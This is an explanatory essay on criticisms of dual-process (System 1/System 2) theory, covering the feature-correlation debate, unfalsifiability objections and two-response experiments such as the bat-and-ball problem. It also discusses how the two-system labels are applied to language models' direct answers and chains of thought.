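# Critiques of dual-process theory and the hazards of applying it to language models

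## What two-system theories claim and what a language model does

Dual-process theories, better known as two-system theories, divide human thinking into a fast, automatic kind and a slow, deliberate kind. Philosophers drew similar distinctions long ago. Psychologists of reasoning began to build theories on the idea in the 1970s, and Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011) made it familiar outside the field. AI researchers have since adopted the vocabulary, calling a language model's direct answer "System 1" and an answer that follows written reasoning "System 2". Both uses have critics, and understanding their objections requires knowing the theory's usual form.

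### The two-system picture

The psychologist Keith Stanovich introduced the labels System 1 and System 2 in 1999 as neutral names for two sets of properties that many authors had already described. *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making* (Frederick, 2005) gives an example of each. Recognising your maths teacher when they walk into the classroom is immediate and effortless. Finding the square root of 19,163 to two decimal places without a calculator takes a learned procedure and the will to carry it through, and no number comes to mind before you work it out.

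The usual list of contrasts runs like this:

| System 1 | System 2 | What the contrast concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | Slow | The time from question to answer |
| Automatic | Controlled | Whether the process starts and runs without any intention to start it |
| Unconscious | Conscious | Whether the person is aware of the steps or only of the result |
| Associative | Rule-based | Similarity and past co-occurrence, as against operations on symbols, as in algebra |
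| Effortless | Effortful | Whether a second task, such as remembering digits, gets in the way |
| Biased | Correct | Whether the answer meets a standard such as logic or probability theory |

Authors differ over which contrasts distinguish the two systems. Kahneman's Nobel lecture, *Maps of Bounded Rationality* (2002), lists speed, control, association and effort, but not consciousness or correctness. *Dual-Processing Accounts of Reasoning, Judgment, and Social Cognition* (Evans, 2008) collects twenty-two pairs from the literature, including "unconscious" and "conscious". The table in *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition* (Evans and Stanovich, 2013) includes the contrast between biased and correct answers, but only as something that often accompanies the two kinds of thinking. The paper defines the two kinds, which it calls Type 1 and Type 2 processes, by whether a process needs working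 memory. The contrast between biased and correct answers matters most for language models, but speed does not in itself make an answer wrong. Kahneman's own counterexample is the chess master, who sees at a glance what a novice cannot.

One of Frederick's puzzles has become the standard illustration. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost?

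Almost everyone's first thought is 10 cents. Kahneman explains this by accessibility, his term for how easily a thought comes to mind. In his account, $1.10 splits naturally into $1 and 10 cents, and 10 cents is about the right magnitude. But if the ball costs 10 cents, the bat costs $1.10 and the pair costs $1.20. If the ball costs b dollars, the bat costs b + 1.00 and the two together cost 2b + 1.00. Solving 2b + 1.00 = 1.10 gives b = 0.05, so the ball costs 5 cents and the bat $1.05.

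Checking the first answer takes one addition, yet about half of the Princeton students who tried the puzzle (47 of 93) got it wrong, as did 56% of those at the University of Michigan (164 of 293). Kahneman infers that people monitor their intuitions only lightly and are often content with a plausible answer that comes to mind quickly.

Frederick offers several signs that 10 cents is the first answer to come to mind, rather than a common slip in arithmetic. Wrong answers cluster on 10 cents instead of scattering. Some people who answered correctly had written "10 cents" and crossed it out next to "5 cents", never the other way round. People who answered 10 cents guessed that 92% of others would solve the problem, while those who answered 5 cents guessed 62%, presumably because they had noticed the trap. People also do much better on a version with no tempting way to split the total, in which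 a banana and a bagel cost 37 cents and the banana costs 13 cents more than the bagel (the bagel costs 12). Together these make a good case that the wrong answer comes to mind first. They do not settle how many of the people who answered correctly had to overcome it, since some may have done so without writing it down.

Two-system theories disagree about what happens between the first thought and the final answer. Evans, Stanovich and Kahneman all hold default-interventionist theories, a name Evans coined. In these theories, a fast process supplies a default answer, and a slow process may then accept, change or replace it. Morewedge and Kahneman (2010), in *Associative Processes in Intuitive Judgment*, accordingly attribute an error of judgment both to the automatic process, which generates a faulty intuition, and to the controlled process, which fails to detect and correct it. In these theories,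 the student who answers 10 cents has either done no slow thinking about the price or done just enough to accept that answer.

Steven Sloman proposed a different kind of theory, which Evans calls parallel-competitive. His paper, *The empirical case for two systems of reasoning* (1996), describes an associative system and a rule-based system that both work on a problem from the start. They can reach different answers at the same time, and the person has to resolve any conflict. The rule-based system can suppress the associative one, but not completely, so 10 cents may still feel right to someone who has just worked out that the answer is 5 cents.

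The two designs explain mistakes differently. If the slow process steps in only after the fast one has produced a default answer, a mistake can mean that the slow process never stepped in, and more time or a better warning might help. If both processes run from the start, a mistake means that the wrong one determined the answer. The hope that extra reasoning will fix a language model's choices rests mostly on the default-interventionist design, in which a slower process can correct a quick first answer.

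### How a language model arrives at an answer

A language model is a neural network that developers train to predict how a text continues. It works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To produce one token, the network takes in all the text so far and makes a single pass through a fixed stack of layers, which yields a score for every token in its vocabulary. Software converts the scores into probabilities, picks a token, adds it to the text and starts the next pass. The number of layers is the same for a hard question as for an easy one. A model that has to reply with a single word has one pass to compute it.

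A language model usually samples the next token, which means drawing it at random according to the probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the leading token. If a token's score is z and the temperature is T, its probability is exp(z/T) divided by the sum of exp(z/T) over the whole vocabulary. Suppose that only two answers are possible, A and B, and that A's score is higher by 1. The model outputs A 62% of the time at a temperature of 2, 73% at 1 and 88% at 0.5. As the temperature falls towards zero, it outputs A almost every time, although rounding in the hardware can still change the result when the scores are nearly tied. The scores are the same at every temperature, so an answer that a model gives a hundred times out of a hundred at temperature zero may have scored only slightly higher than the alternative.

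A chain of thought is intermediate text that the model writes before its answer. For the bat and ball, it might set up the equation above, solve it, and then state "5 cents". The model makes another pass for each token of the chain, and every later pass takes the chain so far as input, so the final answer depends on the chain as well as on the question. Users first prompted models to do this with worked examples or an instruction to go step by step. Reasoning models write a long chain of thought without being asked, because their developers train them to, usually by reinforcement learning, which strengthens outputs that earn a reward, such as a correct final answer. OpenAI's o1 and o3 and DeepSeek's R1 are early examples of reasoning models.

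The model samples its reasoning chain token by token, so chance affects the chain too. The probability of an answer is the sum, over all the chains the model might write, of each chain's probability times the probability of the answer given that chain. If 70% of chains lead firmly to A and 30% lead firmly to B, each chain looks decisive when read alone, but two answers to the same question agree only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Longer reasoning could raise that figure if different chains converge on one answer, or lower it if small early differences grow. We can't tell which will happen from the sampling mechanism alone.

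Users can influence how much a reasoning model writes. OpenAI's developer guide describes an effort setting whose values, depending on the model, range from "none" through "low", "medium" and "high" to "max". The setting guides the length of the reasoning, but the models also adapt to the task and use fewer tokens on simple ones. The reasoning can take from a few hundred tokens to tens of thousands. Users do not see the reasoning text, but the system reports how many tokens it took. They can also cap the output, and if the reasoning reaches the cap, the response may end before any visible answer appears.

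A researcher who compares "low" with "high" effort is comparing two requests, and needs to check how many reasoning tokens the model actually used to know whether the amount of reasoning differed. Comparing reasoning with no reasoning can be harder, because several of OpenAI's recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, reject the setting "none", so users cannot get a direct answer that way.

Researchers also can't always remove chance from the comparison. Microsoft, which offers OpenAI's models to developers, lists temperature among the settings that reasoning models do not support. According to NVIDIA's documentation page *nemoguardrails.llm.openai_reasoning*, most of OpenAI's reasoning models, including GPT-5 and later models in that family, reject a temperature setting. With such a model, researchers can instead ask each question many times and look at the spread of answers.

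The two-system vocabulary caught on because a direct answer is quick and shows no working, while a chain of thought takes longer and proceeds in steps. *From System 1 to System 2* (2025), a survey of reasoning models, bases its whole account on this parallel. It describes earlier models as good at fast decisions but lacking depth, and reasoning models as closely mimicking the deliberate reasoning of System 2. *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) also describes language models as moving from fast, intuitive processing towards slow thinking. Researchers disagree about how far the likeness goes beyond speed and length. The survey also credits System 2 with more accurate judgments and reduced biases, and a reader who accepts the label for a chain of thought may easily assume it has these advantages too.

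### Three senses of consistency

Whether the promise holds for choices depends on what "consistent" means. The word can refer to at least three properties, and a chooser can have one without the others.

Repeatability is giving the same answer when asked the same question again. Suppose a researcher offers a model a choice between a sure $50 and a coin flip for $120 ten times, using identical words and a fresh conversation each time. If the model takes the $50 seven times and the coin flip three times, its repeatability is poor. Standard decision theory describes a chooser by a fixed ranking of the options, and no fixed ranking produces both answers unless the two options tie. A model that splits 70 to 30 will also give different answers to two identical questions 42% of the time, so a researcher who changes the wording, asks once more and sees a different choice has learned almost nothing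 about the effect of the wording.

Invariance is giving the same answer when only irrelevant features of the question change, such as the wording or the order of the options. The best-known failure of invariance comes from a problem that Kahneman devised with Amos Tversky. A disease is expected to kill 600 people. One programme will save 200 for certain, and the other has a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. A second version describes the same programmes by the number of deaths. Under the first programme, 400 people die for certain. Under the other, there is a one-third chance that nobody dies and a two-thirds chance that 600 people do. In *Deep Thoughts and Shallow Frames*, LeBoeuf and Shafir (2003) gave each of 234 Princeton students one of the two versions. The gamble was chosen by 28% of those who read about lives saved and 68% of those who read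 about deaths.

This is a serious fault for decision theory, because the theory ranks outcomes, and here the outcomes are identical. If the description changes the choice, whoever writes the question influences the answer. Someone still has to decide which features are irrelevant, and there is no general rule for doing so. Kahneman and Tversky counted two problems as the same only if people who compare them agree, on reflection, that they are. People who see both versions of the disease problem almost always agree. Even so, Kahneman thought no finite mind could achieve perfect invariance. For example, few people can see that "137 × 24" and "3,288" are the same number without working it out.

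Preferences are coherent when choices across different questions fit together. Someone who picks tea over coffee, coffee over juice, and juice over tea has circular preferences, though each choice is unobjectionable alone. Suppose this person has juice and will pay a cent to swap it for coffee, another to swap the coffee for tea, and a third to swap the tea for juice. They end up with juice again, three cents poorer, and the cycle can repeat. Decision theorists call this a money pump. They also want coherence because it lets them represent preferences with numbers. If a chooser's preferences are complete, contain no circles, and meet some further conditions on gambles, one can assign a number to every outcome and predict that the chooser will pick the option with the highest expected value. No such numbers exist for circular preferences, which leaves no clear basis for saying what the chooser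 values overall.

A model that always picks the first option is perfectly repeatable but fails invariance, because its choice changes when the options are swapped. Another model could give the same answer every time, regardless of wording or order, and still have circular preferences, choosing one drink over a second, the second over a third, and the third over the first. Readers therefore learn little from a report that reasoning made a model "more consistent" unless they know which property the researchers measured.

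The human evidence already gives reason for caution. LeBoeuf and Shafir gave 365 students a range of framing problems, each in one version only, and asked half of them to justify their choices. Framing effects were no smaller among students who gave reasons or who scored high on a questionnaire about how much they enjoy thinking. These are indirect measures of thought, since a short justification may follow a choice that was already made. In a second study, students saw both versions of each problem, and those who enjoyed thinking answered more consistently. Kahneman's explanation is that reflective people are better at noticing that two questions are really one, which doesn't help them when nothing prompts the comparison. A language model that receives each version in a separate conversation is in the same position as the students who saw only one. If deliberation sometimes corrects intuition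 in people, should longer reasoning make a model's choices more consistent, and in which of the three senses?

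## The objection that the features of System 1 and System 2 do not go together

Critics of two-system theories accept that some thinking is fast and some slow, and that people are aware of some of their mental processes and unaware of others. They dispute the further claim that these contrasts go together, so that fast thinking is also automatic, unconscious and effortless. If the contrasts don't go together, each one divides thinking into a different pair of groups, and there is no reason to call one pair the two systems rather than another. Critics have made this objection since the early 2000s, and the theory's leading defenders have changed their claims in response.

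### What the argument has to show

Two-system theories describe thinking with a list of paired features, one column for each system. Critics argue that if there are two kinds of process, features from the same column should usually occur together. They say many processes mix features from both columns, so the list gives no good reason to believe in two kinds.

The expectation that the features occur together comes from the philosophical idea of a natural kind, a grouping where knowing that something belongs to it tells you a good deal more about it. Mammals are a natural kind, but pets and people named Mike are not. Sorensen (2016), in *The Unity of Higher Cognition*, applies this idea to thinking. If there are two natural kinds of process, then learning that a process is unconscious should make it likely that it also works by association. Sorensen uses the philosopher Richard Samuels's word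 "crossover" for processes with features of both System 1 and System 2. A theorist can accommodate a little crossover by dropping the offending feature from the list. But if nearly every feature crossed over, knowing one feature of a process would not let you infer the others.

The psychologists Gideon Keren and Yaacov Schul raised the problem in *Two Is Not Always Better Than One* (2009), arguing that two-system theories lack conceptual clarity and rest on too little evidence. Evans and Stanovich quote them questioning whether the paired features are "uniquely and perfectly correlated" and observing that either/or features allow theorists to claim that the systems differ in kind. But speed, for example, has no natural cut-off. In *How Many Minds Do We Need?* (2015), Mugg settles on about two seconds as a rough limit for "fast". A list of paired features also gives no rule for classifying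 mixed cases. A process that is fast and unconscious but takes effort could be a System 1 process with one unusual property, or a sign that there are three systems. Keren later compared the field to the folk tale of stone soup, in which a stone in boiling water supposedly makes the soup and the cook may add anything else to taste.

Melnikoff and Bargh (2018), in *The Mythical Number Two*, make the most direct version of the argument, using a shorter list of four features. Roughly, a process is intentional if it starts because it serves one of the person's goals, controllable if the person can stop or alter it, conscious if the person is aware of it, and efficient if it uses little attention. According to what they call the dual-process typology, one type of process is intentional, controllable, conscious and inefficient, and the other is unintentional, uncontrollable, unconscious and efficient.

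Four yes-or-no features allow 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 combinations. Under the typology, every process should have one of two combinations, and the other fourteen should be empty. If the features were unrelated, and each were as likely to be present as absent, the two expected combinations would account for 2/16 of all processes, or 12.5%. Arie Kruglanski and Gerd Gigerenzer had made a similar count in 2011 with six features, which allow 64 combinations.

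Suppose, in a looser version of the typology, that half of all processes belong to each type and that each of the four features matches the type 90% of the time, independently of the others. Any two features then agree in 82% of processes (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), which exceeds the 80% that Sorensen proposes, admittedly as an arbitrary figure, for a strong correlation. But all four features agree in only about 66% of processes (0.9⁴ + 0.1⁴). The remaining third have mixed features, even though the example assumes exactly two types.

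So a critic can't refute the looser version just by producing mixed cases. The critic would have to show that they are common, which would take something like a representative sample of mental processes, each scored on all four features. It is hard to see how anyone would draw such a sample, since psychologists have no agreed way to tell where one process stops and the next begins.

Melnikoff and Bargh think defenders of dual-process theory must supply the missing evidence. In a follow-up letter, *The Insidious Number Two* (2018), they summarise their argument that nobody has shown that the features correlate, that there are good reasons to assume they are completely uncorrelated, and that the features themselves are incoherent. The first objection is strong, because people who call a process "System 1" on the basis of one feature routinely assume the rest. The claim that the features are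 completely uncorrelated is much bolder, and a collection of examples can't establish that claim or its opposite.

### Processes that mix the features

The essay *System 2 as working-memory augmented System 1 reasoning* quotes Melnikoff and Bargh's discussion of one of their cases, the bat-and-ball problem. No experimenter has found a way to make people's first thought 8 cents or 13 cents instead of 10, so the first answer is uncontrollable. Yet the process is also intentional, because the answer comes to people who are trying to solve the problem, while someone checking it for spelling mistakes need never think of 10 cents. The process is arguably unconscious too, since people notice the answer but not the steps that led to it.

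Melnikoff and Bargh find the same mixture of intention and lack of control in many of the biases that Kahneman and Tversky documented. In the availability heuristic, for example, people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. The process begins only when they want an estimate, but they can't control how easily the examples come.

Skilled typing combines the features differently, with two from each system. A practised typist intends to write a particular word and can stop halfway through it, as in System 2, but gives the keys little attention and often can't say which finger pressed which key, as in System 1.

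Mugg collects cases involving other contrasts on the usual list. One, from the philosophers Ron Mallon and Shaun Nichols, is the sentence "Martina is from argentina". Most readers spot the mistake at once, even though doing so means applying a rule about capital letters, and people who mark essays find it hard to stop noticing such errors. Other processes are slow but seem to need no control. The Portia spider plans a path to its prey by scanning back and forth for an unbroken line that it can follow. This takes time, but Mugg doubts that so small a brain exercises control in any robust sense. A human example, from the philosopher Peter Carruthers, is sleeping on a problem and waking with an answer.

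Some of these cases are more damaging than others. The spider matters little to a theory of human reasoning. Typing and proofreading are skills, and Evans and Stanovich already count rules practised until they are automatic as Type 1. Such cases count against the contrast between associative and rule-based thinking, but the distinction could still be drawn another way. The bat-and-ball case is harder to dismiss, because defenders of the theory use it to explain what an intuitive answer is.

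The critics also disagree about which correlations would be worth finding. Sorensen thinks automatic processes are fast more or less by definition, which would make the correlation between automaticity and speed true but uninformative. Mugg sees no such definitional link, since a reflex that took several minutes would still be automatic if nothing could prevent it once the trigger appeared. If Mugg is right, researchers who use speed as their test of automaticity are assuming a correlation they ought to check.

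Whether thinking counts as conscious or unconscious depends on which part of the process you ask about. Someone who thinks "10 cents" in response to the bat-and-ball problem is aware of the question and the answer, but not of what happened in between. Evans and Stanovich agree that both kinds of thinking have conscious and unconscious aspects, and they don't use consciousness to define either.

### Defining features and correlates

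Evans and Stanovich had conceded a good deal five years before Melnikoff and Bargh published. Their 2013 paper groups the critics' complaints under five headings and agrees in part with several of them.

| Criticism | Evans and Stanovich's answer |
|---|---|
| Theorists offer many definitions, often vague ones | True, and the spread of labels has been confusing |
| The features do not reliably occur together | True, but a problem only if every feature belongs to the definition |
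| Thinking varies along a continuum | Styles of Type 2 thinking vary by degree, but the difference between Type 1 and Type 2 does not |
| A single process could explain the same results | Describing all thinking as rule-following does not show that one mechanism does it all |
| The evidence is weak or ambiguous | Critics overlook the stronger evidence from experiments, brain imaging and individual differences |

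Evans and Stanovich reply that Stanovich's 1999 table of features brought together a dozen or so theories to show a family resemblance among them. By 2004 a similar list covered 23 theories, and readers then took the tables as checklists. Evans and Stanovich call it a straw man to demand that every feature on such a list occur with every other. They know of no theorist who predicted that only two of Kruglanski and Gigerenzer's 64 combinations would occur, and they doubt that any theory in psychology could meet that standard.

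They propose a short definition in place of the list. A Type 1 process is autonomous, meaning that it runs whenever its trigger appears and does not depend on input from higher-level control. It also makes little demand on working memory, the limited store where people briefly hold and manipulate information. A Type 2 process needs working memory and involves cognitive decoupling, or holding a supposition apart from one's beliefs about the world. Checking the first answer to the bat-and-ball problem requires a little decoupling, because you have to suppose a price that you may then reject.

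Speed, consciousness, association and the rest become correlates, features that tend to accompany one type under certain conditions. Some follow fairly naturally from the definition. A process that relies on a store of limited capacity can't do many things at once, so it will tend to be slow and sequential. Because working memory capacity differs from person to person and is closely related to intelligence, success at tasks that need Type 2 thinking should also be related to intelligence.

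Evans and Stanovich expect correct answers to correlate with Type 2 thinking only when a task is hard to solve from experience and people are motivated to get it right. Type 1 thinking does well where the environment offers reliable cues that people have practised using. It does badly where no such cues exist, or where someone arranges them for their own profit, as supermarkets do with their floor plans. The theory therefore predicts exceptions to the correlation. People with higher cognitive ability generally do better on the Wason selection task, a logic puzzle in which they must choose which of four cards to turn over to test a rule. This advantage largely disappears when experimenters replace the puzzle's letters and numbers with certain realistic situations.

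Evans and Stanovich's best evidence that the definition corresponds to a real distinction comes from an error called belief bias. In experiments by Evans, Barston and Pollard in 1983, people judged whether a conclusion followed from two premises. One valid argument with a hard-to-believe conclusion was that no nutritional things are inexpensive and some vitamin tablets are inexpensive, so some vitamin tablets are not nutritional. People accepted 56% of arguments of this type, compared with 89% of valid arguments with believable conclusions. They accepted 71% of invalid arguments when the conclusion was believable and 10% when it was not.

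So belief and logic both affected people's judgments. Evans and Stanovich concede that this pattern shows only two influences on the answers, which need not come from two kinds of process. Further evidence comes from experiments in which people had to answer quickly or hold something else in memory, which lowered their logical accuracy and raised their belief bias. Evans and Stanovich argue that if time pressure and memory load simply made the task harder, people should have guessed more, and random guessing would weaken the influence of both belief and logic. Whether a single process could still produce the pattern is partly a statistical question. But the result does link one type of answer to working memory, and predicting it doesn't require any of the usual paired features.

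Evans and Stanovich's distinction answers the demand for perfect correlation, but Melnikoff and Bargh later objected that nobody has demonstrated any correlation among their four features. Taking a feature out of the definition means that the theory can hold without that evidence, but doesn't supply it.

### The exchange of 2018

Pennycook, De Neys and colleagues (2018), including Evans and Stanovich, answer Melnikoff and Bargh directly in *The Mythical Dual-Process Typology*. They write that alignment of features is "not a necessary requirement" of their approach, because a dual-process theory could rest on a single either/or difference. They also complain that Melnikoff and Bargh attack a whole class of theories without showing that any particular one assumes alignment, and overlook work in which defenders had explicitly rejected that assumption.

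The joint reply says that a theory needs no correlation between features at all, which goes further than Evans and Stanovich did in 2013. They wrote that there is a clear basis for predicting a strongly correlated set of features, only a few of which belong to the definition. The two positions are compatible, since a theory can predict a correlation it doesn't need, but they face different objections.

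Melnikoff and Bargh's reply focuses on the version without correlations. They argue that a theory has to generate predictions, and that a defining feature that correlates with no other feature allows none. Classifying a process as Type 1 is of little use if you can't then predict its speed, its effort, the person's awareness of it or its chance of error.

Even if "Type 2" means only "needs working memory", the distinction still supports predictions about where each type of process is at work, but each prediction has to be made task by task, with help from some other account of what the task involves. By definition, a Type 2 process will suffer when something else fills working memory, so finding such interference in general would prove nothing. But the definition does not imply that, in the bat-and-ball problem, reaching "5 cents" needs working memory while reaching "10 cents" does not. That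 is a claim about a particular task, and an experiment could show it to be false.

The rejoinder also argues that the defenders still assume what they say they have given up, and quotes several of them as evidence. In a 2017 paper with Bence Bago, De Neys wrote that Type 1 processing "is fast, autonomous, does not require working memory, operates unconsciously". Pennycook and colleagues described Type 1 processes in 2015 as intuitive, fast, autonomous and high in capacity.

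One of the rejoinder's quotations is weaker evidence than it seems because it leaves out a qualification. It includes Evans and Stanovich's remark that autonomous processes tend to be rapid and associative and to use little capacity, but stops just before they add that "these correlated features are not defining". The full passage is consistent with their official view. It still asserts that the features are correlated, though, and Melnikoff and Bargh want evidence for that correlation.

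The habit continued after the exchange. *Advancing theorizing about fast and slow thinking*, a later article by De Neys, introduces the traditional view as a contrast between thinking that is "fast and effortless" and thinking that is slower and takes more effort. De Neys is reporting a tradition, so the wording is weak evidence of what he believes. The joint reply itself is more of a problem. According to Nadurak, in *Dual-Process Theory as a Theory of the Classification of Information*, the reply denies regarding intuition as error-prone but agrees that intuition can produce a skilled response "automatically, quickly and effortlessly", which keeps three of the old features together.

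Melnikoff and Bargh also doubt that many other advocates of dual-process theory share the narrower view. They point out that the joint reply itself acknowledges that researchers, policy experts and some theorists do assume aligned features, so both sides more or less agree on the facts here. People who learned about the two systems from a popular book or a table of contrasts probably learned the version with aligned features, which the theory's leading defenders no longer support.

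### Whether one feature can explain enough

Mugg raised a related objection against Evans and Stanovich three years before this exchange. Psychologists proposed two kinds of thinking largely to explain why people make characteristic errors. Mugg argues that autonomy alone can't explain these errors, so defenders who want to explain them have to bring back the features they dropped.

His main example is Tversky and Kahneman's problem about a woman called Linda. People read a description of her that suggests she is a feminist, and then judge whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is also a feminist. Most choose the feminist bank teller, which can't be right because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

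If an autonomous process produces this answer, its autonomy might explain why the answer comes to mind first and why people settle on it when they don't think further. Autonomy doesn't explain, however, why people think of the feminist bank teller rather than the bank teller. The process's speed and low demand on capacity don't explain this either, since a fast process could just as easily have favoured the other answer. The usual explanation is that Linda, as described, resembles a feminist more than a bank teller, or that her description brings feminism to mind by association. But Evans had argued that Type 1 processes need not be associative. In Mugg's view, defenders must either leave the error unexplained or return to the old cluster of features, with all its exceptions.

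A defender could reply that no single theory has to explain everything about an error. Theories of similarity and association can explain which answer comes first, while the distinction between types explains when people will replace it. Evans and Stanovich describe evidence on the second question from experiments by De Neys. People who made the Linda error responded faster than those who avoided it, and loading people's working memory sharply reduced the number of correct answers. The working-memory account predicts the effect of the memory load, which similarity alone does not.

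The reply works, but it removes much of the two-system picture's appeal. On the older view, knowing that an answer came from System 1 also explained its content, because System 1 produced answers by association. On the narrower view, it shows only that the answer needed little working memory, so the content needs a separate explanation.

Mugg doubts that the narrower view even adds a new kind of process to psychology. Researchers already distinguished processes that use working memory from those that don't, and renaming them Type 2 and Type 1 is not a discovery unless we learn something more from the new names. Evans and Stanovich's best answer is that needing working memory reliably goes with intelligence, slowness, and correct answers to certain kinds of problem. If so, we do learn something more. But this is the position of their 2013 paper, and it requires evidence for each correlation.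 If they fell back on the claim that no correlation is necessary, they would avoid that burden but concede Mugg's point.

Evans and Stanovich define an autonomous process as one that must run when its trigger appears, but Mugg points out that you can read about Linda and ignore the question, or stop paying attention. Once you start to think about what the description implies, you may be unable to stop the feminist answer from coming to mind, but you did not have to start. Melnikoff and Bargh's remark about the bat and ball raises the same problem. If a defender counts the wish to solve the problem as part of the trigger, the process depends on a goal, which makes it harder to say that it runs without input from higher-level control.

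Another worry is that the definition of Type 1 is too broad. Sloman observed that laughing when tickled would qualify, and Mugg adds sneezing and breathing. Theorists can limit the definition to reasoning, though Mugg answers that they must then explain what reasoning is. This does less harm than the problem of explanation, because researchers are unlikely to confuse reflexes with judgments in practice. But it shows how little Type 1 processes need to have in common. Evans and Stanovich themselves say that Type 2 has the more coherent definition, and that Type 1 includes innate responses, emotional reactions, unconscious learning and practiced habits. Type 1 is closer to a name for everything outside Type 2 than to a description of a single mechanism.

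The critics have therefore won the argument about the list. Evans and Stanovich now reject the inferences that the table of contrasts encourages, including that a fast answer comes from a Type 1 process and that a Type 2 process gives a correct answer. But Melnikoff and Bargh have not shown that the features are unrelated, and their examples could not show it. Defenders can still support the claim that, on certain problems, filling working memory makes people worse at reaching one answer and more likely to give another. This claim is testable because it predicts which task people will do worse on and which answer they will give instead, although critics have questioned whether the wider theory rules out enough to be testable.

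Anyone who uses the labels therefore needs separate evidence for each feature. Measuring how long a person took to answer doesn't establish whether the answer required working memory, whether the person was aware of the steps, or whether the answer is likely to be right. The same is true of a language model's chain of thought, where length is the easiest feature to measure and the others have to be checked one at a time.

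## The objection of unfalsifiability, and experiments on first and second answers

The philosopher Karl Popper called a theory falsifiable if some possible observation would contradict it. Critics say that two-system theories fail this test because a researcher can always credit an answer to one system or the other after seeing it. The objection is most serious when the answer is the only evidence of which system produced it, as when a researcher attributes "10 cents" in the bat-and-ball problem to System 1 and "5 cents" to System 2 from the answers alone.

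Suppose a researcher also records how long people take. There are four possible results, and two-system theorists have an explanation ready for each.

| Result | Available explanation |
|---|---|
| Fast and wrong | System 1 supplied a default answer and System 2 never stepped in |
| Slow and right | System 2 replaced the default answer |
| Fast and right | Practice has made the correct answer automatic, so System 1 supplied it |
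| Slow and wrong | System 2 stepped in, but only to find reasons for the first answer |

Any of these explanations may be true in a given case. Practice does make some correct answers automatic, and people do sometimes think hard to defend a hunch. But if researchers choose the explanation after they know the result, no result can count against the theory. Testing under memory load doesn't solve this problem if they also interpret those results after the fact. When an effect they credited to System 1 weakens under load, they can credit it to System 2 instead and keep the theory unchanged.

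Defenders reply that "dual process" names a family of theories, including accounts of logical errors, moral judgment, cooperation and persuasion. The general idea they share predicts very little. A particular model predicts more, because it specifies which answer comes first on a given task and what has to happen before another answer replaces it. A commentary published with *Advancing theorizing about fast and slow thinking* makes a friendly comparison between dual-process theory and Barbapapa, a cartoon character who can take any shape, and recommends the general theory as a benchmark from which researchers can develop more specific ones.

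This defence is reasonable, but if one model's failure doesn't count against the whole family, another's success can't be strong evidence for it. Someone who cites the belief-bias experiments as evidence for two kinds of thinking should be equally willing to count failed predictions against that idea.

### What a strict model predicts

A strict default-interventionist model of the bat-and-ball problem assumes that the fast process can supply "10 cents" but not "5 cents", and that people deliberate only after it has supplied an answer. The model therefore predicts that almost nobody will say "5 cents" if an experimenter prevents deliberation. It also predicts that anyone who reaches "5 cents" after deliberating started with a different answer, and that people who settle on "10 cents" without deliberating will show no sign of having registered the correct answer.

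The psychologist Wim De Neys uses the term "exclusivity" for the key assumption that the fast process cannot produce one of the answers on the problems that interest these theorists. In these problems, a tempting answer conflicts with logic or arithmetic. Fast answers can still be correct on other problems, since any educated adult knows at once that 2 + 2 is 4.

A theorist could drop exclusivity from a default-interventionist theory and say that the fast process offers "10 cents" to some people and "5 cents" to others, and that deliberation may change either answer. But the theorist could then no longer attribute correct answers to deliberation and wrong ones to its absence. According to De Neys, this is why the usual explanation of bias depends on exclusivity.

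Earlier evidence seemed to favour the strict model. People who gave the supposedly deliberate answer tended to take longer and to score higher on tests of cognitive ability, and hurrying people or loading their memory often made that answer less common. Later, larger studies found weaker effects. De Neys cites a 2020 study by Lawson, Larrick and Soll, who put people under such constraints while they solved a wide range of classic bias problems. Average accuracy fell from 62% to 52%. If every correct answer had needed deliberation, and the constraints had prevented it, accuracy should have fallen to the level of guessing, but it stayed at about 84% of its original level.

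### First answers under pressure

In 2011, Valerie Thompson and colleagues published a more direct test, the two-response experiment. People see a problem and give the first answer that comes to mind as quickly as they can. They then see the problem again and take as long as they like to give a final answer. In a 2017 study, Bence Bago and De Neys made the first stage harder by combining time pressure with a memory task, whereas earlier researchers had usually imposed only one of them.

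Each person can be wrong twice, right twice, wrong and then right, or right and then wrong. On the strict model, hardly anyone should be right twice. But *Advancing theorizing about fast and slow thinking* reports that, on the bat-and-ball problem and other classic bias tasks, people whose final answer was correct had often given the same answer at the first stage. Some switched from a wrong answer to a right one, but De Neys describes this as rare. Much of the evidence comes from his own group, though other researchers have reported the same pattern.

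The finding concerns people who end up with the right answer, who may be a minority. A wrong answer can tempt most people at first even if most of those who finish with the right answer had it from the start. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 people take part, and that 60 are wrong twice, 25 are right twice, 10 go from wrong to right and 5 go from right to wrong. Seventy people start with a wrong answer, but 25 of the 35 who finish with the right answer (71%) had it from the start. Deliberation raises overall accuracy only from 30% to 35%.

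The two-response design can therefore show how many of the people who solved the puzzle had to change their minds, which Frederick's crossed-out answers could not.

Lucky guesses could inflate the number of people who seem to be right from the start. Suppose that the strict model is true and that hurried people guess. With two options, half of those who later work out the answer would already have picked it by luck, and with four options, a quarter would have. If people have to type in a price, very few will hit on 5 cents by chance. If just over half of the people who end up correct were also correct at first, that would therefore be strong evidence against the strict model when the question is open-ended, but weak evidence when there are two options.

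Defenders of exclusivity can also object that participants may have deliberated a little before giving their first answer. De Neys replies that the researchers who first argued for exclusivity relied on the same kinds of constraint, deadlines and memory tasks, so they can't easily dismiss them now. Two-response experiments often apply both at once. And when Bago and De Neys shortened the deadline or made the memory task harder, the results typically did not change. This last reply is the strongest, because tighter constraints should have made early correct answers less common if those answers came from hasty deliberation.

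None of this can settle the matter completely, because dual-process theory doesn't specify how many seconds, or how much memory load, separate intuition from deliberation. Someone can always say that the deadline wasn't tight enough. De Neys accepts this and writes that "exclusivity cannot be empirically falsified". That is a serious admission from someone working within the dual-process tradition, although it applies to only one assumption. He also calls the matter "ultimately an empirical question" in his reply to commentators who think that exclusivity holds in some other areas of psychology. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless he means that evidence can make exclusivity more or less plausible without ever ruling it out.

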